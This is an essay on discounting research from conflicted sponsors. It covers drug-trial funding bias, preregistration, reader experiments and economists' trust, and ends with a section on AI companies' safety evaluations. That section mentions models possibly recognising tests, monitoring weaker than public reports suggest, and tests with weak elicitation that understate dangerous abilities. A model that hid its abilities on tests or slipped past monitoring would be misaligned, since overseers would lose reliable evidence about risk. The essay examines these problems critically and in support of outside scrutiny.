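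Studies in some fields have found little or no effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found a ratio of 1.01. Only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, so it had few trials to compare with the industry-funded ones and could have missed a real difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the review of 178 hand surgery trials mentioned earlier, found no relation between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder.

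The philosopher Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that researchers should give up the idea of funding bias altogether. Cochrane defines bias as a systematic error in results, and Roig-Loscertales says nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which company money causes one. Roig-Loscertales also uses a case study to show that company-funded trials don't always produce different results from others, and warns against treating private funding as a kind of original sin.

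The case study is evidence against assuming that every company result is inflated, as is the ratio of 1.06 for funding alone. But Oostrom offers a mechanism by which sponsorship could change reported results, since unfavourable sponsored results reached journals less often. Someone who reserves the word "bias" for errors within a trial can accept this and still say there is no funding bias, but that definition leaves out the effect of unpublished trials.

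### What happened when trials had to register in advance

If missing and reworked results cause most of the sponsorship effect, preregistration should reduce it. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was close to zero in trials preregistered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, and 0.19 in the rest.

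The second comparison is less reliable than the first because only 12% of the sample was preregistered. The timing isn't conclusive either, since the United States passed a law in 2007 requiring many trials to post their results, and researchers' attitudes to openness were changing anyway. Turner and colleagues found that journals had published every trial of the two newest antidepressants in their sample, which fits any of these explanations.

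Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of selection in the results. Researchers usually set the threshold for statistical significance at 5%. If nobody selects or adjusts results, those that just reach this threshold should be about as common as those that just miss it. A jump in the number of results at the threshold suggests that researchers reanalysed their data until they reached significance, or didn't report the near misses.

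One study examined the main outcomes of 4,810 pre-approval drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. In the 1,206 trials that sponsors registered after the start, results were 54% more common just above the threshold for statistical significance than just below it. The 3,604 preregistered trials showed no significant jump. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed none in either group. This pattern would be expected if people had adjusted the results that mattered more for approval. Most of the jump came from trials registered after more than a tenth of their running time had passed.

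To check whether honest sponsors are simply more likely to preregister, Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, and the difference between preregistered and other trials remained. It also remained when they allowed for blinding, independent monitoring committees and lead researchers from outside the company, none of which had a comparable effect. They don't claim to have proved that preregistration is the cause, because a sponsor might still preregister the trials it has least reason to tamper with.

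That doubt matters less to a reader than to a regulator. If careful sponsors preregister and careless ones don't, a reader can treat preregistration as a sign of a credible trial, even if it doesn't change how sponsors behave. A regulator who made it compulsory would gain only if it changed their behaviour. The sign would become less useful if careless sponsors started preregistering without changing anything else they do. They could do this fairly easily, because the registry doesn't require a complete analysis plan and lets sponsors edit their entries later, although it keeps the old versions.

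Decker and Ottaviani cite two other studies that found weaker benefits. One found no sign that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias in medicine. The other found that preregistering economics experiments made no difference unless the researchers had also written a full analysis plan.

Their test also can't detect a trial whose sponsor posted nothing. Of the trials that met their criteria, only 43.5% had posted any results, and fewer than one in ten had posted the exact figures the test needs. Even for those, a smooth distribution doesn't prove honesty, because some kinds of selection don't show up in the distribution.

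### What a discount should depend on

These findings allow a rough estimate of how much to discount a company's results. Suppose a manufacturer's antidepressant trial reports an advantage of 0.50 standard deviations. Going by Oostrom's averages, a reader should cut this to about 0.28 if the trial came out in 2005 or before, and to 0.43 if it came out later. If the company preregistered the trial, there may be no reason to cut it at all. Halving every company result would give 0.25, which is nearly right for the old trial but much too low for the others. Many drugs in common use went through their main trials before 2005, so the larger discount still matters.

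The funder's role is the next thing to check after preregistration. A company that supplied free pills to a university team had less opportunity to influence the results than one whose employees analysed the data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. It includes a model statement disclosing that the drug company Merck had a role in the study's design, data collection, analysis and interpretation, and in writing the report. Reports of older trials often give much less detail, and 35% of trials in the COMFIT database don't even disclose who paid.

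The type of outcome measured also seems to matter. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compared trials published from 2013 to 2015 using odds ratios, where a higher ratio means a bigger benefit. For outcomes that patients care about directly, the odds ratio was 1.50 with for-profit funding and 1.27 in each of the two other funding groups. For surrogates, such as laboratory values that stand in for a patient's health, it was 3.72 with for-profit funding and about 1.6 in the other groups. These trials tested different treatments, so companies may have had drugs that were very good at changing laboratory values. But a company that can choose the surrogate can also pick the one its drug changes most, as happened with the heartbeat drugs of the 1980s.

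Researchers have even more discretion when they combine other people's data or rely on a model. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Every study sponsored by a drug company concluded that the company's statin was good value. Some of these studies compared competing statins, which can't all be better value than each other. An economic model needs assumptions about prices, future illness and how long people keep taking their pills, and a sponsor can influence the result through any of them.

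Reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight show a similar pattern, though the sample is small. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. Both groups received similarly poor ratings for their methods, so a reader could not have predicted the difference in results from those ratings.

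Sponsorship may also have a larger effect when the sponsor has more at stake. Oostrom found larger effects for drugs that were among the first of their kind and, with less certainty, for drugs that later sold well. Inflated trial results could have raised those sales, though, so the sales may not be the reason for the inflation.

A company's interest doesn't always favour a large effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 studies of whether statins protect animals from clogged arteries. Studies without industry money reported larger benefits, although 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal studies are too optimistic, while an academic may need a striking result to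 get published. Discounting only the industry-sponsored studies would have raised a reader's estimate of what statins do for animals, although such a discount is meant to lower it.

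## How much readers discount, and how much they should

Company funding seems to have inflated some results a lot and others hardly at all, so a calibrated reader would discount some company-funded studies heavily and others not at all. Researchers have tested whether readers do this by showing people the same study with different statements about who funded it.

### Doctors and invented drugs

Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), the experiment that prompted Drazen's editorial. They approached 503 American internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 replied. Each read abstracts of trials of three invented drugs. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* describes the design. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, and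 the abstracts named either no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or a drug company. In the most rigorous trial of the cholesterol drug, neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking it, and the researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In the least rigorous, everyone knew, and the researchers measured only cholesterol.

The internists' odds of reporting more confidence in the results were five to six times as high for a rigorous trial as for a weak one. Funding mattered less, since those odds were only about twice as high for an NIH trial as for a company trial. The odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were also about twice as high for an NIH trial. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes Kesselheim as saying that doctors discounted company trials by a similar amount whether the trials were good or bad.

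Part of the gap may be extra credit that readers give the NIH, since many of its panels fund only the top tenth of proposals. But company trials also did worse than trials with no named funder, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. In the company version, the lead author was also a consultant to the firm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the grant from that of the personal tie.

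Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility when industry funded them. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that rigour "should be a primary determinant" of how much doctors believe a trial. It was one in their own data, where rigour affected doctors' ratings much more than funding did.

The doctors also had defenders. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, argues, much as Brody did, that a published article can't show every decision behind a trial. The Incidental Economist agrees that it can be rational to discount company trials for this reason, but adds that it is unclear by how much.

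The internists apparently marked all the trials down equally, whatever their rigour, which is harder to defend. Large, demanding trials are harder to run repeatedly and report selectively, so the discount for hidden studies should usually shrink as rigour increases.

### Readers who didn't know the purpose

The internists knew the experiment was about funding, according to the NEJM post. That may have drawn their attention to a line they would normally skip. Two European experiments concealed their purpose and found little or no effect.

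Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. They removed the drugs' names and asked each of 354 French general practitioners to read one abstract. Average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.6 when the abstract didn't mention money, 3.8 when it named the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' financial ties. Chance could explain all these differences.

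In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) gave Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Those who read that a drug company had funded the trial rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10, and the others rated it 4.76.

The Dutch result is stronger evidence of a small effect than the French one. Naming the NIH rather than a company as the funder doubled the odds of a higher rating, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. That would be about 1 point on the French scale and 0.7 on the Dutch. The French trial can't rule out a fall of 1 point when readers saw both the funding and the authors' ties, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The Dutch trial does rule out a fall of 0.7, because its interval extends only to a fall of 0.47.

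The psychiatrists trusted the trial less when its results favored the new drug. They gave it 4.29 when the drug did better than an established one, and 5.10 when it worked no better and had serious side effects. Tijdink and colleagues suggest this was because the psychiatrists knew how often failures go unpublished. But the gap was the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. A reader who took the company's motives into account would have trusted good news less, and bad news more, when it came from the company than when it came from someone else. The psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, but they didn't apply that belief to the abstract they were rating.

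Readers may discount an article more when its authors have closer ties to an interested company. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* reports that *BMJ* readers found an article on shingles less believable if its authors worked for an invented drug company than if they worked at a clinic and declared no competing interests.

### What researchers cite and recommend

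Rating an invented abstract has no consequences for a doctor's patients or career. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) instead examines how medical researchers treated more than 17,000 real articles published in seven journals between 1988 and 2008.

Articles that disclosed company ties had over two and a half times as many citations as the rest. Companies tend to choose productive scientists, so this gap doesn't show that researchers admire such ties. Original research articles with ties still had 31% more citations than those without after Leuz and colleagues allowed for the authors' earlier citations, their institutions and the type of study. To find a discount, they needed comparisons in which quality differed less.

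A University of Chicago programme recommends new studies to family doctors, choosing from articles that experts have nominated as good and important. The programme was less likely to recommend nominated articles with disclosed ties than those without.

In another study, Leuz and colleagues used the tighter disclosure rules that many journals adopted around 2001 and 2002. They looked at researchers who published an article with no disclosure and, a few years later, disclosed a company tie in a different article. They compared later citations to the first article with citations to articles by similar researchers who never disclosed a tie. After the disclosure, citations to the first article fell by up to 7%. Its text hadn't changed, so readers seem to have reinterpreted it after learning of the author's tie.

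The fall was larger for review articles, which readers should discount more because their authors have more freedom to choose what to emphasise. It was also larger for lesser-known researchers. Readers have less of a record by which to judge them, but a famous researcher's sponsor can hide a failed trial just as easily.

Citations are a rough measure of belief, because scientists can cite a paper they only half believe and rarely say so. Leuz and colleagues found that only 3% of citations to the much-criticised Vioxx trial of 2000 were negative. A 7% fall in citations could therefore accompany a much larger loss of trust. Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust, though. Leuz and colleagues mention one study in which it made no difference to referees in emergency medicine, and another in which it led patients to trust a source more.

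### Silence and selected samples in the laboratory

A disclosure statement tells readers that someone had an interest, but to read a source strategically, they also have to think about what it left out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game much like the earlier example of a company with a certificate. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer. In theory, this should lead to unravelling.

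In the experiment, players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding low numbers was profitable because many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly found out what the silent players had hidden.

In the earlier example with four grades, if buyers put a silent company at grade 2.2 instead of grade 1, companies with grades 1 and 2 both do better by hiding their certificates. Silent companies then have an average grade of 1.5, so buyers overrate them by 0.7. Buyers could learn from such mistakes if they saw the hidden certificates afterwards, but doctors rarely find out what was in an unpublished trial.

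Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested Di Tillio and colleagues' theory of biased trials in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection*. Some participants played researchers who could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the result. Those playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts. The evaluators departed from it, although they mostly responded in the right direction when conditions changed. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate, even where the theory predicts a credibility crisis. Compared with honest samples, manipulation left evaluators who leaned against approval worse off, as predicted, but left those who were neutral or leaned towards approval better off.

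### A survey of economists and the public

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. In 2023 the researchers surveyed 1,280 members of the American public and 1,246 academic economists, 469 of whom belonged to leading research networks. Respondents read short descriptions of nine findings, two from science and seven from economics, and said how much they believed each one. They then learned randomly assigned details about the author, the funding or the data, and said how these changed their trust.

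On average, learning of a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28%. The effect varied a great deal with the kind of conflict:

| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper and control which findings came out | −52% |
| The author, who found that chief executives are underpaid, was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
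| The author had a consulting fee from a firm with a stake in the finding | −40% |
| The author had a research grant from such a firm | −34% |
| A company supplied the data, and the result favoured its industry | −27% |
| A company supplied the data, and the result hurt its industry | −13% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

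The first and last rows describe the same study of a payments company, with the same data. Respondents reacted most strongly when the company had a review right, which would let it report selectively. Once they knew the company had given up that right, its involvement didn't reduce their trust in the study. The amount of money mattered much less. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%.

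Respondents were less good at judging evidence that went against the source's interest. When a ride-sharing company's data showed that the service did more harm than good, the public's trust still fell by 21% on learning where the data came from. Economists' trust fell by only 5% or 6%. Some fall may be reasonable, since outsiders can't check private data. That reason doesn't apply to another case, in which someone who had written a book in favour of higher taxes found that higher taxes don't help growth. Economists trusted this finding slightly more after hearing about the book. The public trusted it 19% less, the same drop as for the opposite finding.

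Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own fields. A $1 million fee for a study of a trading strategy reduced trust by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms, but by only 15% among financial economists. When the author of a supermarket merger study had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a supermarket chain, trust fell by 23% among industrial organisation specialists and 39% among financial economists. Specialists didn't trust the finding less to begin with, as they should have if they reacted less because they already expected the conflict. Barrios and colleagues conclude that specialists underestimate the bias of their closest colleagues.

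The order of the rows in the table is more reliable than the percentages. Respondents chose phrases, and Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat undermines" as a 20% fall and "seriously undermines" as a 50% fall. When they asked the AI model GPT-4 Omni to put numbers on the same phrases, it gave 50% and 75%. Respondents also knew that the survey was about conflicts of interest. Only 8% of the ordinary economists and 18% of the leading ones responded.

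### From lost trust to a discount

A 28% fall in trust understates the discount if readers suspected a conflict before anyone told them about it. Barrios and colleagues correct for this. Let *T* be a reader's credence in a finding when they know the paper has no conflict, and *C* their credence when they know it has one. The discount they want is

*D* = 1 − *C*/*T*

Before the disclosure, the reader doesn't know which kind of paper this is. If they think a share λ of papers are conflicted, their credence is the average

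*P* = λ*C* + (1 − λ)*T*

On learning of the conflict they drop from *P* to *C*, so the fall in trust that the survey measures is *r* = 1 − *C*/*P*. Replacing *C* with (1 − *D*)*T* in both equations gives

1 − *r* = (1 − *D*) / (1 − λ*D*)

and solving for *D* gives

*D* = *r* / (1 − λ(1 − *r*))

To estimate λ, Barrios and colleagues examined 551 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2019 and 2023 and found a potential conflict in 39% of them. With *r* at 0.28, the discount is 0.28/(1 − 0.39 × 0.72), which is coincidentally also 39%. The discount would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts and 49% if they expected them in 60% of papers.

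The share that matters is the one readers had in mind, which the survey didn't ask about. For the payments study, though, the answers imply it. Trust fell to 0.48 of its starting level if the company had a review right and rose to 1.12 if it had waived it. The starting level has to be an average of these two:

0.19 × 0.48 + 0.81 × 1.12 ≈ 1

So respondents behaved as if they had assumed a 19% chance of a review right. The same calculation gives 26% for leading economists, 28% for other economists and 6% for the public. In the *American Economic Review*, 21% of papers used data that the owner could refuse to share, and 4.5% disclosed an explicit review right. If all the papers with a review right used such data, about a fifth of restricted-data papers had one. The economists' suspicions were about right, or slightly too strong, while the public hardly considered the possibility until someone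 mentioned it.

The formula also helps to interpret the European experiments. If doctors assume that a company probably paid for any drug trial, they learn little from having this confirmed. Suppose they put the chance at 68%, the share of industry-funded trials in Siena and colleagues' sample. The French doctors' drop from 3.6 to 3.2, if it was real, would then imply a discount of about 28%. The Dutch psychiatrists' much smaller drop would imply a discount of about 7%.

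### What a discount of 39% means

Barrios and colleagues describe a conflicted paper as worth 61% of an unconflicted one. Their measure compares readers' credences after reading, which depend on what the readers believed beforehand, so the figure does not mean that a conflicted paper provides 61% as much evidence.

Their model of bias shows the difference. It starts with a study that tests for an effect. If the effect is real, the study finds it with probability 0.8, known as its *power*. If there is no effect, it reports one by mistake with probability 0.05, the usual significance level. A positive finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. Now suppose that, because of a conflict, one in five studies that should have found nothing significant reports a positive finding anyway. The likelihood ratio becomes

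(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.84/0.24 = 3.5

This drop from 16 to 3.5 is the same for every reader. The discount on Barrios and colleagues' measure isn't:

| Credence before reading | After an unconflicted paper | After a conflicted paper | Discount on their measure | Discount for a paper that changes no one's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 56% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 17% | 47% |
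| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2% | 9% |

The last column covers a paper so biased that its likelihood ratio is 1, which means it has no evidential value. Its discount on this measure is only 47%, because a reader who starts with a credence of 0.5 stays there, and 0.5 is 53% of the 0.94 they would have reached after an unconflicted paper. The discount would be 100% only if the reader's credence fell to zero, as if a positive finding had disproved the claim.

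A discount of 39% can be mild or close to total, depending on the reader's initial credence. For a reader who started at 0.5, it reduces the credence after reading from 0.94 to 0.57. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.35, so the paper loses about nine-tenths of its strength on a logarithmic scale. For a reader who started at 0.1, the same discount leaves a ratio of 5.8, and the paper loses less than 40% of its strength.

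Barrios and colleagues put the discount for a review right at 58%, a figure that is even harder to interpret. At that discount, a reader who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before reading a paper supporting it would give it 0.40 afterwards. Selection can make a favourable finding uninformative, but it can't make the finding evidence against the claim if the sponsor reports favourable results at least as often when the claim is true as when it is false. The discount would therefore be too large for this reader, though it might be reasonable for one who started at 0.1. We can't tell from the survey which case is typical, because people reported how far they believed each finding after reading it, but not before.

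This also counts against Barrios and colleagues' proposal to apply a consistent discount to conflicted papers in literature reviews, court cases and academic promotions. Multiplying every credence by 0.61 would treat a surprising claim and a familiar one very differently even if the bias was the same. A reviewer would do better to reduce the likelihood ratio, and to reduce it further when the data owner had a right to review the paper than when the owner had waived that right.

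### Whether the discount matches the bias

Barrios and colleagues offer several checks on whether readers' distrust reflects actual bias. They pooled 53 medical papers on industry ties and found that the odds of a favourable result were 1.39 times as high with ties as without. For randomised trials the figure was 1.26, so if half of independent trials are favourable, 56% of trials with industry ties are. For a group they call observational studies, it was 22.4, which would raise 50% to 96%. This group includes research on tobacco and indoor tanning, and many of its papers compared authors' conclusions instead of their results, so the 22.4 isn't a clean measure of bias in observational drug research. But it does suggest the discount should depend heavily on the type of evidence, whereas Kesselheim's internists discounted strong and weak designs alike.

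A second check puts figures from research on central banks' bond-buying into the bias model. With a starting credence of 0.5, conflicts in 60% of papers and a bias of 0.5, the model predicts a 16% fall in trust. In the survey, trust fell by 14.5% when an author had been an expert witness for the government. But this close match depends on the inputs. With a starting credence of 0.1, the model would predict a 55% fall. Barrios and colleagues chose a bias of 0.5 because all the papers by central bank staff found a significant effect, compared with half of the others. In their own model, however, a bias of 0.5 would raise that share only from half to three-quarters. Raising it to 100% requires a bias of 1, which increases the predicted fall in trust to 26%.

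In the online magazine ProMarket, Stucke and Bentley criticised an earlier draft for its estimate of how common conflicts are. They point out that the 60% figure only counts authors who work for central banks, although a bank may also have indirect influence because it tends to appoint people who already believe in intervention. Halving the figure to 30% would raise the prediction from 16% to 26%, even with the original bias.

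Their larger objection is that bias lasts longer than the disclosure. Later papers build on a conflicted study, others cite only those later papers, and eventually a whole field can rest on the original bias even though none of its current authors has a conflict. Stucke and Bentley give an example from American competition law. In 1979 the Supreme Court called the antitrust laws a "consumer welfare prescription", an idea it took from a book by the legal scholar Robert Bork. More than 400 court decisions have since cited the consumer welfare standard, but only 16 cited the book. A judge who would have discounted Bork's argument had no reason to discount the later decisions. Stucke and Bentley recommend continually bringing in independent experts who can challenge what everyone else is repeating.

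The formula still holds, but this objection limits where readers can use it. Ten papers that rely on one company's dataset share any selection bias in that data, so a reader should discount them together and not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

Barrios and colleagues also compared their results with the articles recommended by the Chicago programme for family doctors. By their account, a disclosed tie reduced an article's chance of being recommended by between 7% and 16.5%, well below 39%. They suggest that experts hesitate to snub powerful colleagues in public. In economics, they found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts. Readers may well express distrust of conflicted work when surveyed, yet use it like any other work.

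### Discounting by the wrong features

Readers tend to discount too little unless something has made them suspicious. The players in Jin, Luca and Martin's game were too trusting when information was withheld, the American public hardly considered that a data owner might control a paper, and the Dutch psychiatrists barely reacted to a funding statement. When readers are asked about a conflict of interest, their trust falls sharply, sometimes by more than any plausible bias would justify.

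The more persistent problem is that readers base their discounts on the wrong features. They discount large, rigorous trials as much as weak ones, many members of the public distrust even results that hurt the source, and specialists discount least for the conflicts they should understand best. None of the disclosure experiments described here told some readers that a study was preregistered and others that it wasn't, although preregistration was one of the best signs of a trustworthy company trial.

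Going by Oostrom's figures, a reader who took 28% off every company result would discount the older antidepressant trials too little and the preregistered ones too much.

The payments study suggests that readers can do better with more useful information. Most disclosure statements name the funder, so readers learn that someone had a motive but not whether the funder could have acted on it. Barrios and colleagues want journals to publish the agreements under which companies share their data, and to refuse papers that the data owner could review for any purpose except to protect confidentiality. Readers would also have to believe what authors disclose. In the survey, 78% of economists called their own past disclosures fully adequate, but only 2% said the same of their profession's.

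## Weighing safety research published by AI companies

Respondents in the payments study cared whether the company could have blocked the paper, and readers of AI companies' safety research have good reason to ask the same about it. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, test their own models for dangerous abilities and for *misalignment*, a tendency to pursue goals the developers didn't intend. They publish some of the results and cite them as evidence that the models are safe enough to use. Because they sell the models, they gain if readers accept that conclusion.

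Turner and colleagues found unreported antidepressant trials in the FDA's files, but nobody outside an AI company can look up the tests it ran and didn't report. In 2026, however, outside evaluators saw some of the unpublished material and described how it differed from what was made public.

### What the public reports left out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version of this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far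 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In this case, the unpublished evidence was less reassuring than the published. A company might withhold such examples to look better, or to avoid showing attackers where its monitoring fails. The reader should make the same correction either way, because the likelihood ratio depends on which evidence the company publishes, not on why it withheld the rest.

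A true sentence can also leave out the uncertainty behind it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. That is less than two, but most readers of the public sentence would have pictured a smaller number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

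The same section of Anthropic's February report had been weaker. METR (2026) wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

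In all three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case. A reader who heard only that an outside evaluator had agreed would trust the company's next report more than these reviews justify.

### Tests that make a model look weaker

The drug sponsor in the five-study example wanted successes, so extra attempts helped it. In tests for dangerous abilities, a company that wants to show that its model can't help anyone build a weapon benefits when the model fails, so it gains from giving the model few attempts and poor tools. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show its full ability.

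*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples of weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts can produce a change this large by itself, since a model that succeeds in 15% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 73% of the time. On part of another test of research ability, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but the company's tests had not been good evidence of that.

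The companies also rarely explained what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its threshold for high risk, and didn't say how it had decided. If a company would reach the same verdict whatever the scores, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1. The scores may still be informative, so a reader can use them and ignore the verdict.

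Companies have since replaced all these models, and some now explain their reasoning at much greater length. Anthropic's August report divides its case on misalignment into eight claims and lists its limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

AI companies choose which subjects to study as well as which tests to run. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared safety papers from leading AI companies with papers from American universities. They found that the companies increasingly studied how to train and test models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found little research on persuasive and addictive features. As with Coca-Cola's support for exercise research, the papers on training may be sound and still draw attention away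 from problems the companies study less.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Both companies have given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

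The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms of the Anthropic arrangement in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The assessors themselves have given the most detail about the OpenAI arrangement, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

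| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and records; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
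| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators can say about gaps | Whether they think a redaction was justified | What OpenAI refused, and how that limited their conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay of a few months matters because the company may by then have replaced the model that the finding is about. If Apollo learns something from talking to OpenAI's staff, it can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

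OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its six weeks with a handful of models aren't comparable to what employees have. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month assessment. Apollo might now be unable to tell whether the models could act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. If Apollo finds nothing wrong, that shouldn't reassure readers much, because an assessor who can't look in the right places will find nothing whether or not there is a problem.

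A company with the right to redact a review may use it heavily or not at all. Anthropic could have blocked the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

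When METR's verdict is published without the evidence, readers can't check whether METR drew the right conclusion and have to trust its judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should avoid this where they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust difficult judgement calls as well. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders spot an evaluator that is too friendly with the company. Anthropic replies that some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

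### What a veto does to a favourable review

A company's power to block a safety review doesn't always weaken the evidence from a review it allows to be published. Suppose an evaluator judges whether a company's risk is low, and is right 80% of the time whether the risk is low or not. A published verdict of "low" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the company could have blocked an unfavourable verdict but hired only this one evaluator, the ratio is still 4. The same is true of a sponsor that runs a single study and publishes it. If the company could hire three evaluators who work independently and release just one favourable review, the ratio falls to 0.992/0.488, or about 2.0.

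The veto does more damage when the verdict is unfavourable, because readers then see nothing. They can infer something from a report's absence only if they knew that a review was under way. Apollo and Transluce announced their pilots before publishing any results, which is similar to registering a trial. If either report fails to appear, people will know to ask what happened.

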